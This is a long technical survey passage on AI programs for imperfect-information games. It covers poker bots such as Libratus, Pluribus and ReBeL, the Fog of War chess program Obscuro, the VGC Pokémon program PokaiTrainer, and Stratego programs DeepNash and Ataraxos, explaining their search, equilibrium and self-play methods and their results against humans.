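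Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Superhuman AI for Heads-Up No-Limit Poker*, point out that DeepStack's opponents did not specialise in the two-player game. Their own program, Libratus, faced four who did: Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou. In January 2017 the four played a total of 120,000 hands against it over 20 days, sharing $200,000 partly according to their results. Libratus won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand and beat each of them individually. Its margin was smaller than DeepStack's, but its win is better evidence of superhuman play because the opponents were stronger and the match was longer.

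Before play, Libratus calculated a strategy, called the blueprint, for a simplified version of the whole game, and it used this for most of the first two betting rounds. From the third round, it solved the rest of the hand in finer detail. To keep the new solution compatible with the blueprint, the solver let the opponent, for each possible hand, either play on or take a fixed payoff equal to that hand's estimated value under the blueprint. If the opponent bet an amount that the simplified game didn't include, Libratus solved again with that bet added. In smaller test games, this was less than a tenth as exploitable as rounding the bet to the nearest included size. Each night during the match, Libratus also calculated replies to some of the opening bets its opponents had used most. These replies work against any opponent and were not an attempt to exploit the four players.

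Search made Libratus much stronger. Without it, the blueprint lost to Baby Tartanian8, the winner of the 2016 computer competition, by 8 per hand, which was within the margin of error. With search, Libratus won by 63 per hand. Solving later positions without the protection is riskier. In tests on small games, it reduced exploitability below that of the protected method in one case but raised it nearly tenfold in another.

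### Six players and no guarantee

Equilibrium strategies are much less appealing in games with more than two players. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which players choose points on a ring and want to be as far from each other as possible. Spacing themselves evenly is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many even spacings. If each player calculates a different one and follows it, the result probably isn't an equilibrium. This can't happen in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, because any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other. Equilibria are also much harder to compute in games with more than two players.

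For Pluribus, their six-player poker program, Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed to beat strong humans rather than to find an equilibrium. They still used CFR to compute a blueprint, which took eight days on a 64-core server and would have cost about $144 in cloud computing. During play, Pluribus searches ahead without a network that evaluates beliefs. Where the search stops, it lets every player choose among four ways of continuing, which are the blueprint and versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. An unbalanced strategy does badly because opponents can switch to the continuation that exploits it.

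In the first of two experiments, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against 13 professionals, five at a time, each with more than $1 million in career winnings. It won by an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. In the second, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which beat them by an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15. The result against Ferguson alone was not statistically significant. Both margins are only about two standard errors above zero, so the size of Pluribus's advantage is uncertain. But the professionals in the first experiment lost even though Pluribus's strategy was fixed and each player kept the same alias, which let them track one another's habits.

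These results show that the missing guarantee doesn't prevent strong play in six-player poker. They are weaker evidence about games in which players gain by forming alliances, which poker's rules forbid. The objection doesn't apply to competitive Pokémon, because even the format with four creatures on the field has only two players.

### Training the network with the search

DeepStack learned from random poker situations, which Brown and colleagues compare to learning Go from boards with stones scattered on them. Its builders had to use poker knowledge to keep the examples sensible. ReBeL, which Brown and colleagues introduced in 2020, generates its examples by playing itself. It solves a position by searching a few moves ahead, using its current value network to evaluate the positions where the search stops, and records the value it finds for every hand at the starting position. It then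 moves to one of the positions where the search stopped and solves that, repeating the process until the game ends. Training on the recorded values improves the network, which improves later searches. In a simplified form of hold'em, a network trained on random beliefs about the players' hands learned nothing useful, while one trained by self-play became hard to exploit.

Search is still difficult after a real opponent moves, because it must start from beliefs that depend on the opponent's strategy. Suppose ReBeL plays the defender in the stay-or-switch turn and calculates that the attacker strikes 50.01% of the time. The best reply to exactly that mix is always to switch, but an attacker who foresaw this could win 0.70 by aiming at the replacement. ReBeL instead stops its calculation at a random iteration and uses both players' strategies from that iteration. A single run may produce a lopsided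 reply, but the replies average out to an approximate equilibrium.

ReBeL beat Dong Kim, who had done best of the four humans against Libratus, by 165 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard deviation of 69. It averaged under two seconds a hand. Its developers still chose the bet sizes it could use, at most nine at a time.

Student of Games, by Schmid and colleagues, keeps the self-play training but changes the search. It begins with a small tree and alternates between updating regrets throughout the tree and adding new positions where play is likely to go. This lets one algorithm handle both poker, where a short search can cover most options, and games that need long plans. It beat Slumbot, the strongest openly available poker program, by 7 thousandths of a big blind per hand, though ReBeL had beaten Slumbot by 45. In Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives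 chase a fugitive who is usually invisible, it won 55% of games against PimBot, a program that searches over guessed locations. PimBot was allowed 10 million simulations per move and did no better than with 1 million.

Student of Games is more general than AlphaZero, a program designed for games without hidden information, but it won only two of their 400 games of Go. Its running time grows with the square of the number of iterations because its regret updates cover the whole tree. It also has to list every private situation a player could be in.

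### Fog of War chess

That last requirement rules out Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares their pieces can move to and win by capturing the king. Two-player hold'em has about 1.6 million combinations of private hands. In Fog of War chess, a million positions often fit one player's observations, but a public belief state would need far more, because it must include every position that either player might think possible, every position the other might think they think possible, and so on. Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, calculate that this set can reach 10¹⁸ positions. Two very different boards can belong to the same set, linked by nine levels of such reasoning.

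Their program, Obscuro, never constructs the set. It keeps a list of the positions consistent with its own observations, samples at most a few hundred, and combines them with the part of the previous move's search that is still relevant. It drops a position once it knows that the opponent knows that Obscuro has ruled it out. This keeps the search small while preserving enough of the opponent's uncertainty for Obscuro to bluff. Like Student of Games, it then alternates between improving its strategy with a variant of CFR and adding positions to the tree. Dropping positions this way isn't guaranteed to work in general, because a position outside the search could affect the right move.

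Obscuro has no specially trained value network either. It scores the positions at the end of each line of search with Stockfish 14, an ordinary chess engine that assumes both players see the whole board. That assumption causes strategy fusion in determinized search, but Obscuro makes it only after accounting for hidden information in the earlier moves. Replacing Stockfish with a simple count of pieces and visible squares made the program much weaker, but it still scored 55% against the previous best program, compared with 85.1% for the full version.

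Obscuro won 97 of 100 completed games against human opponents rated between 1450 and 2006, then beat the top-ranked player 16–4. Both matches used three minutes per player plus two seconds a move. The second match took place over two days, so the top-ranked player could study the first ten games overnight. Obscuro ran on ordinary consumer hardware.

It also randomizes among at most three moves and often plays just one. A version that randomized more freely lost to it by about 70% to 30%. Equilibrium play requires randomness, but an approximate calculation gives some probability to bad moves, and removing them was a net gain even though it made play more predictable.

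### What the recipe relied on

All the poker programs considered only a few of the many possible bets. Student of Games considered four or five actions instead of 20,000, which works because bets of 200 and 201 chips lead to nearly the same game. Chance was also simple, since it entered only when the dealer turned over cards. Players acted one at a time, so each step of the search branched on a single player's options. In theory, a search can handle simultaneous moves by treating one player as moving first in secret, but it then has many more combinations of moves to consider.

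Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, add that CFR-style methods struggle when games are long and players have much private information. Their network beat Slumbot at no-limit hold'em without searching during play. Obscuro eased the limit on hidden information, but in its game players alternate turns, choose from only a few dozen moves each turn and face no chance events. As Yu points out, VGC violates all three of poker's conditions.

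## Equilibrium search in two-against-two Pokémon

A VGC player commands two creatures at once. Suppose each creature has four moves that can hit either opponent, and either of two reserves can replace it. That gives ten options per creature and 98 per pair, because both creatures can't swap for the same reserve. The opponent has about as many, so there are nearly 10,000 combinations. Random events can turn each combination into hundreds of different positions, whereas a bet in poker leads to exactly one. Searching one turn exhaustively would produce around a million positions or more, each of which must be solved separately.

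PokaiTrainer (Yu, 2026) is the first program to search for an equilibrium in two-against-two Pokémon. Like Student of Games, it keeps a public belief state, solves each position with CFR, grows the search tree as it goes and trains its value network through self-play.

A few programs for one-against-one battles had calculated equilibria before, but only when nothing was hidden or after the program had guessed the hidden information. According to pmariglia's instructions, an early version of Foul Play had a mode that made assumptions about the opponent and then used Gambit, a game theory package, to find an equilibrium. pokemon-labs' *Oak* also solves for equilibria, in first-generation battles where both teams are known.

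The 2022 bachelor's thesis *Nash equilibrium estimation in competitive Pokémon using search and supervised learning* shows how such a method can fail. Its equilibrium player looked one turn ahead and faced Mariglia's older expectiminimax bot, which looked two turns ahead. Each could see the other's team. When both scored positions with the same handwritten formula, the equilibrium player won 62% of battles with simplified teams but only 17% with realistic ones. A neural network trained on human games raised its win rate with realistic teams to 30%. The thesis identifies the accuracy of the scores as the bottleneck. An exact equilibrium of a table with wrong entries can be a poor strategy for the real game, and PokaiTrainer has far more entries to fill in.

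### Every result of a turn in one pass

The official games and Showdown pick one outcome at random for each chance event and continue from there, so a program has to replay a turn many times to estimate how likely each result is. Yu wrote a simulator, PokaiEngine, that can instead follow every possible outcome and return all the results with their probabilities in one pass.

Most of the forks are unnecessary. In Mariglia's Shadow Ball example, a target that survives the attack has 7, 5, 3 or 1 hit points left. Foul Play replaces these with their average, 4, while PokaiEngine keeps all four values in one position and splits it only if the difference matters. If a later hit takes five points, the creature always faints in Foul Play's search but has a one-in-four chance of surviving in PokaiEngine's. PokaiEngine can treat uncertain statistics the same way, splitting a position when, for example,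 the speed order depends on them.

On 500 random opening turns, listing at most 32 branches took one millisecond on average and assigned 0.7% of the probability to the wrong outcomes. Replaying each turn 256 times on Showdown took about half a second and misplaced 2.6%. For the version that played people, Yu kept at most eight branches per combination and dropped any with a probability below 2%. The remaining branches cover about 97% of the probability but leave out some cases where two unlikely events happen together. For example, if one attack has a 10% chance of missing and another has a 10% chance of a harmful side effect, the program ignores the 1% chance that both happen on the same turn.

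The engine also has to match Showdown's rules. In the first comparison, Showdown produced a result missing from the engine's full list on six of the 500 turns. Yu traced these to four bugs and fixed them.

### One payoff table for each world

Yu uses "world" to mean a set of four creatures that the opponent may have brought. There are 15 worlds at team preview and at most six on later turns.

Team preview is itself a matrix game. Each player chooses one of 15 selections and one of six opening pairs from it, for 90 options a side. The program solves the 90-by-90 table and draws its own selection from the result. It then blends the opponent's half of the solution with statistics on what people tend to bring to form its initial belief about the opponent's selection.

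Every later turn is a Bayesian matrix game, in which there is a separate payoff table for each world and only the opponent knows which table applies. The value of a position is

*V*(β) = max over σ₁, min over σ₂ʷ, of Σ_w *b*(*w*) Σ_{a₁,a₂} σ₁(*a*₁) σ₂ʷ(*a*₂) *U*_w(*a*₁, *a*₂).

The terms are as follows:

- β is the public belief state, made up of the visible position and the belief *b*.
- *b*(*w*) is the probability that world *w* is the real one.
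- σ₁(*a*₁) is the probability that the program plays action *a*₁. It has no *w* attached, because the program doesn't know the world.
- σ₂ʷ(*a*₂) is the probability that the opponent plays *a*₂ in world *w*. The opponent has a separate mix for each world.
- *U*_w(*a*₁, *a*₂) is the payoff if the players choose those actions in that world. The program takes every result on the engine's list, multiplies the value of the resulting position by its probability, and adds these up.
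- The maximum and minimum mean that the program picks the mix that does best against an opponent who replies as well as possible in every world.

If the attacker in the stay-or-switch turn thinks there is an 80% chance of a Grass creature in reserve, the turn is a game of this kind with two worlds. Striking half the time gives the attacker a 55% chance of winning in both worlds, so the formula gives 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.55. Any other mix gives less. PokaiTrainer scores a loss as −1 and a win as +1, so a 55% chance of winning is 0.10 on its scale.

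Because σ₁ is the same in every world, the program has to find a single mixed strategy that works across all of them, which avoids the strategy fusion of determinized search.

The program solves these games with CFR, keeping one set of regrets for itself and one for the opponent in each world. It runs 300 iterations on the current position and 100 on each later one. Before choosing a move on the ladder, it squares the probabilities in its mix and rescales them, so a 60–40 mix becomes about 69–31. This favours the better moves, but in Yu's tests it made the program do slightly worse against an opponent who knew its strategy.

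### Shortlists and a spending limit

Solving the full tables for several turns ahead would still take too long, so a policy network gives each pair of actions a probability and the search keeps only the most likely pairs. At the current position, the program considers all of its own options but only 16 of the opponent's. At later positions it considers 16 for each side, which reduces nearly 10,000 combinations to 256. The search reserves a third of the opponent's places for pairs that include a switch, and a third of the rest for pairs that use Mega Evolution, a once-per-battle transformation, so that such pairs stay in the search even if the network gives them low probabilities.

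The choice of shortlist strongly affects the win rate. Yu's earliest ladder versions left Protect off the shortlist on 48% of the turns when the opponent could legally use it. Ranking the opponent's actions by the network's probabilities, averaged over the worlds, fixed this and raised the same network's win rate in test games from 42% to 58%. On the ladder, the shortlist still contained the opponent's actual pair of actions on only 64% of the turns where Yu could check. It contained each creature's individual action 97% of the time, so it mostly misses unusual combinations of familiar moves.

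The search tree starts small and grows one continuation at a time. To decide where to add the next one, the program walks down from the current position. It draws a world from its belief, then an action for each player, then one of the engine's results, and it stops at the first position that isn't yet in the tree. Half the time it draws a player's action from the average mix that CFR has found so far. The other half, it takes the action with the highest

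value + *c* π(*a*) √*N* / (1 + *N*ₐ),

where π(*a*) is the policy network's probability for the action, *N* is the number of visits to the position, and *N*ₐ is the number that chose this action. This resembles the rule in Foul Play, except that the policy network directs attention towards plausible moves from the start.

Yu stops the search when it has used up a budget of computing work, because positions differ greatly in how much work they need. Adding a full turn uses one unit and adding a forced replacement uses a hundredth of a unit, and both use more when more worlds are possible. The budget was 32 units by the end of training.

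### A value for every world

A transformer with 5.4 million parameters, small by current standards, scores the positions where the search stops. Its input includes the visible position, the probability of each of the 15 selections the opponent might have brought, and a summary of what the opponent's hidden statistics might be. One part of the network suggests moves for the shortlists. The other gives a value for each selection, and the program averages these values, weighted by the selections' probabilities. For example, if three selections remain possible, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values +0.4, −0.1 and +0.2, the position is worth 0.20 − 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.21.

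This is the counterpart of the poker networks that return a value for every hand. It works in VGC because open team sheets leave few selections to consider. There are far too many possible stat allocations to treat this way, so Yu leaves them out of the list of worlds and gives each opposing creature a few candidate allocations instead. These usually include the three most common in a collection of public teams, given the stat alignment shown on the team sheet. A few generic allocations share a further 15% of the probability, in case the opponent has built something unusual.

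### Updating the belief after a turn

After each turn, the program reruns the same actions in the engine for every candidate and records the engine's probability of the actual outcome. Damage and turn order both count as evidence.

Suppose an opposing creature is fast with probability 0.6 or bulky with probability 0.4, and it then moves before the program's own creature. According to the engine, this order has a probability of 0.9 if the creature is fast but only 0.1 if it is bulky, because a slower creature goes first only through a chance effect. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the creature is fast rises to (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.54 / 0.58, or about 0.93. If it moved first again on the next turn, the probability would rise to 0.99.

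The program never rules out a candidate on one observation. It raises any likelihood below a twentieth of the best one to that level. If the bulky version could not have moved first, the program would use a likelihood of 0.045 instead of zero and assign probability 0.97 to the fast version. This limits how much small errors in the menu or the engine can distort the belief, but the program learns a little more slowly from conclusive evidence.

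The program updates its beliefs about the opponent's selection in a similar way. When a creature appears on the field, the program rules out every world without it. It also multiplies each world's probability by how often the opponent's solved strategy would have chosen the observed action there, as in the stay-or-switch example. Players keep the same team for a whole best-of-three set, so the program carries its estimates of the statistics from one game to the next. In the ladder runs, it could also add a new candidate when the observed turn order fitted none of the existing ones.

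### Training on solved values and real results

Yu began by training the network to imitate people on 122,804 ladder battles containing 2.56 million decisions. Those records show which reserves a player brought only if they appeared in battle, so at first the network gave every world the same value. It then learned to distinguish them through self-play.

Self-play ran for 32 rounds and about 83,000 games, with teams drawn from 663 that players had made public. The program searched at every decision and learned from the results of its own searches. For the world that was really in play, the value network's training target was

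*y* = (1 − λ)*V* + λ*z*,

where *V* is the value from the search, *z* is the final result of the game, and λ was 0.5. If the search valued a position at +0.3 and the program went on to win, the target was 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65.

The target combines search values with real results because each offsets a weakness in the other. Many of the search's values come from the network, so training on them alone could reinforce the network's mistakes. Real results don't have that bias, but the result of a single game depends heavily on luck. When Yu removed the real results for two rounds, the program played equally well but its estimates began to drift. Worlds other than the one actually being played have no real result, so their target is the search value alone.

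The network also learned from up to 96 positions inside each search tree, not only from the positions reached in the games. Once per game, the program changed details of the current position, such as hit points or status conditions, and played that version to the end too. This gave the network examples of lopsided positions that equal players seldom reach.

Self-play took roughly 250 hours on Nvidia L40S graphics processors, and training took 15 hours on an A100. Yu puts this scale at two to three orders of magnitude below that of ReBeL, DeepNash and Student of Games. *Stockfish for RBY* had objected to such methods because of their computing requirements and complexity. For VGC with open team sheets, the computing requirements turned out to be modest, but the method was still complex because it needed a new simulator, a belief tracker and a specialised solver before training could start.

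Progress had nearly stopped by round 32. After eight more rounds with a smaller search budget, the new network won 50.8% of 1,024 games against the old one. An extension with twice the budget peaked at 54.5% and then fell back to about 50%. Yu thinks more data and a larger network might restart progress. The whole run used a single random seed, so nobody knows how much the final strength would vary between runs.

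### Two runs on the Showdown ladder

The trained program played people in two runs of 75 best-of-three sets, starting each run with a new account and using 16 public teams of average strength. In the second run it searched much longer, with eight times the budget. It also considered more of its own moves at later positions and ran twice as many CFR iterations there.

| | Standard search | Longer search |
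|---|---|---|
| Median time per decision | 2.7 seconds | 23 seconds |
| Sets | 44–31 | 45–30 |
| Games | 95–84 | 98–77 |
| Elo at the end | 1376 | 1397 |
| GXE at the end | 73.7% | 71.9% |

Across the runs, PokaiTrainer won 89 sets and lost 61, a win rate of 59% with a 95% confidence interval from 51% to 67%. Yu reports a level of 1350–1400, since the accounts kept returning to that band after brief periods of success. The opponents' average rating was about 1320. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 1375, the middle of Yu's band, should beat one rated 1320 about 58% of the time, which agrees with the record. PokaiTrainer was therefore better than the typical opponent it met, but well short of the top. In one-against-one random battles, a bot that also combines self-play with search had reached first place on its ladder that August, according to its developer's forum post *Jaxcalibur*.

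The longer search had won about 60% of games against the standard version in testing, but its advantage on the ladder was only 2.9 percentage points. With fewer than 180 games in each run, chance alone typically produces a difference of about five points, so the runs can't show whether the extra time helped against people.

Yu didn't tell the ladder opponents that they were playing a program, and Showdown's published rules didn't forbid it at the time. In October 2026, Smogon's *Initial policy on bots* announced a compulsory register for bots and made running an unregistered one a bannable offence. Future programs will probably have to play people under different conditions, so their ratings will be harder to compare with these.

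### Where the solved game differs from the real one

PokaiTrainer solves a game in which the opponent already knows which four creatures the program has brought and what their statistics are. This makes the program cautious, because the value it calculates is one it could still expect if the opponent had guessed everything, to the extent that the rest of the model is accurate. But the calculation also leaves out any benefit from hiding a reserve or bluffing about one. Foul Play has the same limitation. The poker programs have to track what each player might hold, because a poker player whose cards were known could never bluff. In VGC, tracking the possible reserves alone would mean considering up to 36 combinations of selections after the opening pairs appear, instead of six.

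The treatment of the opponent's statistics errs in the other direction. The opponent in the solved game has one mix of actions per world, so it plays the same way whether its creature is fast or bulky, whereas a real opponent knows which it is and can act on that. The program also assumes that the statistics of different creatures are independent, although players build teammates to work together. Yu accepts this to save computation and hasn't measured how it affects play.

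The value network's most persistent fault is that it overestimates the final result early in the game. On about 36,000 self-play positions, a network from the second round overestimated the result by 0.28 on the first two turns, on a scale from −1 to +1, and by almost nothing after turn seven. Yu also built pairs of positions that differ in one fact, such as which creature is faster, so that one is a certain win and the other a certain loss. The network's values for each pair should differ by 2, but in rounds 17 to 20 the average gap was only about 0.2.

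Search hides much of this late in a battle, when it can look ahead to the end. On 33 endgame positions, the least accurate network's estimates were outside the correct range 79% of the time, but the search using that network landed inside the range. Early in a battle, the search has to rely on the network's estimates, and neither longer searches nor further training removed the bias. Yu suspects that luck is partly responsible, because a single win or loss is weak evidence about the value of a position on the second turn. Self-play also seems to supply too few examples of hopeless positions. Even after Yu retrained the value part of the network on real results alone, it rated positions that were certain to be lost at +0.22.

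Every result so far depends on open team sheets. With closed sheets, a short list of options per creature might no longer cover what people bring. Yu expects some form of Bayesian inference to work but hasn't tried it at that scale. The same problem arises in OU.

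## Learning by self-play, from StarCraft and Dota to Stratego

Equilibrium search depends on a list of what the opponent might hold. PokaiTrainer can keep one because open team sheets leave at most 15 selections of four, but a Stratego player faces about 10³³ possible setups. Self-play learning doesn't need this list. The network chooses moves using only the information a player would have, and training adjusts it slightly after each game. Over millions of games, positions that look the same to the player occur with many different hidden arrangements, and the network learns which moves do well on average across them. Choosing a move then takes one pass through the network, however many arrangements are possible. Perolat and colleagues trained DeepNash, their Stratego program, this way.

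Such a network can develop something like a belief without being trained to. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained one for an online war game in which each player hunts for the other's hidden base. They compared the focus of one of the network's attention heads, the components that determine which parts of the input it draws on, with the true location of the base. The board was divided into 64 blocks, so a random guess would be right 1.6% of the time. Before the two sides had met, the head focused on the correct block on 3% of turns. After they met, but while the base was still out of sight, it focused on the correct block on 32% of turns, and on the correct block or a neighbouring one on 79%. The correlation doesn't prove that the network uses this information to choose moves.

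### Why plain self-play can go in circles

In policy-gradient learning, a program plays a batch of games with its current policy and then makes each move it played more or less likely. The direction and size of the change depend on the move's advantage, which is how much better or worse the move turned out than expected from that position. A value network, usually part of the same network as the policy, estimates the expected result. The most widely used version, proximal policy optimization (PPO), limits how far one update can shift the policy.

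In self-play, each player adapts to an opponent who is also adapting, which can keep both from settling on a strategy. Suppose the attacker and defender in the stay-or-switch turn both start at 50–50 and learn smoothly at the same rate. Striking does better than aiming at the replacement, so the attacker strikes more often and the defender responds by staying less. Once the defender stays less than 37.5% of the time, aiming at the replacement does better and the attacker strikes less. When the attacker strikes less than half the time, the defender starts staying more often again. The attacker's chance of striking swings between about 38% and 62%, and the defender's chance of staying between about 26% and 50%, forever. If they learn in larger steps, they overshoot and the swings grow.

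CFR handles these swings by averaging its mixed strategies, which it can do because it keeps a table. A neural network has no such table, so developers would have to store every past version of the network or train another to imitate their average. Perolat and colleagues consider the first option memory-intensive and the second prone to error.

### A league and a pool of past versions

One remedy is to keep past opponents in training, so that a defender who drifts into always switching still meets attackers who aim at the replacement.

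AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, trained against a league of opponents. StarCraft II players build economies and armies in real time on a map that is mostly hidden from them. In the league, main agents were meant to become strong all-round players, main exploiters trained to beat the main agents, and league exploiters looked for weaknesses across the whole league. An exploiter can be useful without being a good player, because it only has to take advantage of one weakness until the main agents correct it. AlphaStar also learned from records of human games. In 2019 it reached Grandmaster, the top tier of the official ladder, with a rating above 99.8% of ranked players.

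OpenAI Five controlled a team of five characters, called heroes, in Dota 2, a real-time game in which two teams try to destroy each other's base. It learned without human games, playing mainly against its current version but also against past versions, and training adjusted how often each one appeared. Its designers also rewarded progress during a game instead of relying only on wins and losses. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0, and it then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public. These games used only 17 of Dota's more than 100 heroes, so OpenAI Five had far fewer possible teams to choose from than human players normally do. Choosing heroes is the closest thing in Dota to building a Pokémon team.

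Perolat and colleagues regard training against past opponents, using human data and adding extra rewards as helpful tricks that lack theoretical foundations, are hard to tune and don't transfer easily to new games. Populations of opponents can also become very large, since representing a good mixed strategy may take an enormous number of separate policies. For DeepNash, they instead changed the game that the players were learning.

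### Regularized Nash dynamics

DeepNash's method is called regularized Nash dynamics. It gives each player a reference policy and charges them for moving away from it. If a player with policy π chooses action *a*, the opponent with policy π′ chooses *a*′, and the ordinary reward is *r*, the player's modified reward is

*r* − η log(π(*a*) / π_ref(*a*)) + η log(π′(*a*′) / π′_ref(*a*′)),

where η sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference attacker strikes half the time, the current attacker strikes 80% of the time, and η is 0.2. Each strike then costs the attacker 0.2 × log 1.6, or about 0.09, while each attack aimed at the replacement earns a bonus of about 0.18. The last term passes the opponent's penalties and bonuses to the player with the sign reversed, so one side's gain remains the other's loss.

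Training repeats three steps:

1. Modify the rewards using the current reference policies.
2. Let both players learn in the modified game until their policies settle.
3. Make those policies the new references, and start again.

In the mathematical version of step 2, the players follow replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary game theory:

dπ(*a*)/dτ = π(*a*) [*Q*(*a*) − Σ_b π(*b*) *Q*(*b*)].

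Here τ is learning time and *Q*(*a*) is the expected modified reward for action *a*. Actions that do better than the player's average become more common. Without the penalty, this rule produces the endless circles in the stay-or-switch turn. The penalty makes the players' strategies spiral in to a single fixed point, and Perolat and colleagues show that their distance from that point shrinks exponentially.

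The penalty holds both players near their references, so the first fixed point isn't an equilibrium of the real game. Moving the references corrects this. With η at 0.2 and references that start at 50–50, the stay-or-switch turn goes as follows.

| Repetition | Attacker strikes | Defender stays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 44% |
| 2 | 56% | 38% |
| 3 | 53% | 34% |
| 4 | 50% | 34% |
| 6 | 48% | 37% |
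| 8 | 50% | 38% |
| Equilibrium | 50% | 37.5% |

The policies themselves approach the equilibrium, so averaging them is unnecessary. A larger η makes each repetition settle faster, but it also keeps the policies closer to the references, so more repetitions may be needed.

For Stratego, neural networks estimate everything in this procedure, and each repetition lasts for a fixed number of learning steps rather than until play settles. The proof of convergence covers the idealized method, not the neural-network version. DeepNash's input includes its own pieces, the types that each opposing piece could still be, and the last 40 moves. It learns to arrange its pieces and to move them in the same training process. The network always gives every legal move some probability, which leads to occasional blunders, so the last stage of training removes very small probabilities and rounds the rest. A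 few rules also catch obvious mistakes during play.

### DeepNash against bots and people

DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of eight older Stratego programs, none of which it had played in training. Most of its few losses to one of them, Celsius1.1, came after that program captured pieces early with a high-ranking piece, a gamble that usually fails but sometimes wins a decisive lead.

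DeepNash bluffed in its games against people. In one game, it chased an opponent's 8, the third-highest rank, with a hidden Scout, one of the weakest pieces. The opponent mistook the Scout for the Marshal and lost their Spy trying to capture it. In another game, DeepNash had lost a 7 and an 8 and was behind in material, but the opponent had revealed most of their strongest pieces and DeepNash had revealed none of its remaining ones. It estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and it won.

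In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, an online games site, which placed it third in both the site's 2022 and all-time Stratego rankings. Google DeepMind (2022) presented the ranking as a sign that the program was hard to exploit. Sokota and colleagues dispute this reading. Most serious players had already left Gravon, whose final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people, and DeepNash's opponents were far below the top level. They also didn't know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness to exploit repeatedly. DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9 at the 2023 Stratego World Championship. It lost to most of the highest-ranked players who faced it, including Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion.

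### Ataraxos weakens the penalty instead

Researchers built leagues, populations and special algorithms because they believed that plain self-play fails when information is hidden. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2026) tested that belief on standard small games, where exploitability can be measured. It found that an ordinary policy-gradient method with a simple penalty, when carefully tuned, matched or beat the specialised alternatives, including methods based on CFR and on populations of opponents.

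Sokota and colleagues applied the same idea to Stratego in Ataraxos. They posted a preprint in November 2025, and *Nature* published the paper on 30 September 2026, according to *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026).

DeepNash keeps the strength of its penalty fixed and changes the reference, whereas Ataraxos keeps its reference for moves fixed and weakens the penalty for departing from it as training goes on. That reference is a player who picks a movable piece at random and then moves it at random. In the stay-or-switch turn with a 50–50 reference, the attacker strikes 56% of the time and the defender stays 44% of the time when the penalty is 0.2. These figures fall to 53% and 38% at 0.05, and to 51% and about 37.5% at 0.01, which is almost exactly the equilibrium.

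A weaker penalty also damps the swings less, so the updates must shrink too. Ataraxos begins training with a strong penalty and large updates, which lets it improve quickly without going in circles, and ends with a weak penalty and small updates. Over about 42,000 rounds of training, the penalty fell from 0.05 to 0.002. The learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, stayed at its maximum for about 2,300 rounds and then fell to a twentieth of that. Sokota and colleagues found that the program remained underdeveloped if they weakened the penalty too slowly. When they weakened it too fast, the program improved rapidly at first, then stopped mixing its moves and could learn little more, and it was often easy to exploit.

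Most moves in a long game hardly affect the result, so Ataraxos learns only from the quarter of moves with the largest estimated advantages, positive or negative. This made each round of training about 2.5 times as fast. It also made the program learn more from the same number of games, for reasons its builders haven't fully explained.

A separate network chooses the setup, placing the 40 pieces one at a time. It learns directly from who won, while the move network learns from the games those setups produce. Ataraxos surrounds its Flag with Bombs in about two-thirds of its setups. Human players found that its setups were less predictable than their own and placed more strong pieces near the front.

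### Guessing the pieces before each move

Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos also searches during play. A second network, trained on games between copies of the finished program, estimates the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces. It has 57 million parameters, about four times as many as the move network. It guesses the pieces one at a time, taking its earlier guesses into account, so it can produce a consistent arrangement of all the pieces. During training, the developers randomly switched off parts of this network to help it cope with human opponents, who don't play like Ataraxos.

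Before each move, Ataraxos draws a set of arrangements from this network and tries every legal move against each of them. If it has 25 legal moves, it draws about 40 arrangements and plays out 1,000 continuations. Each continuation lasts 40 moves, and the move network chooses every move after the first for both sides. For each legal move *a*, Ataraxos averages the value network's estimates of the positions reached to get a value *q*(*a*).

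This resembles Foul Play's sampling of possible teams, but it avoids the worst effects of strategy fusion. In Ataraxos's continuations, each simulated player sees only what a real player would see, so neither can use a plan that depends on knowing the other's unrevealed pieces.

Ataraxos also doesn't just play the move with the highest value. It makes one more learning update, for this decision only:

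new probability of *a* ∝ [e^*q*(*a*) ρ(*a*)^α π(*a*)^β]^(1/(α+β)).

Here π is the move network's policy, ρ is the random reference player, α is 0.002 and β is 0.02. Suppose there are only two moves, and ρ gives them equal probabilities while π gives them 60% and 40%. If the search values the second move 0.03 higher on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, that move's probability rises to about 73%. An advantage equivalent to 1.5 percentage points in winning chances therefore reverses the preference, but Ataraxos still plays the first move more than a quarter of the time. Staying close to π also limits the damage when the search's values are accurate only against opponents who play like Ataraxos.

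The search uses the same update as training, so it doesn't need the list of private situations that a public belief state requires. It added about 120 Elo points in tests and took 1.26 seconds a move on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor. It can't improve indefinitely with more computing time, because it imitates a single update.

### Twenty games against Pim Niemeijer

Niemeijer has also won 15 Dutch championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. He played 20 games against Ataraxos online over three weeks, for $1,000 plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Sokota and colleagues told him in advance that the program wouldn't adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness in one game and exploit it in the next. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who had advised the DeepNash team, considered this a large handicap for the program.

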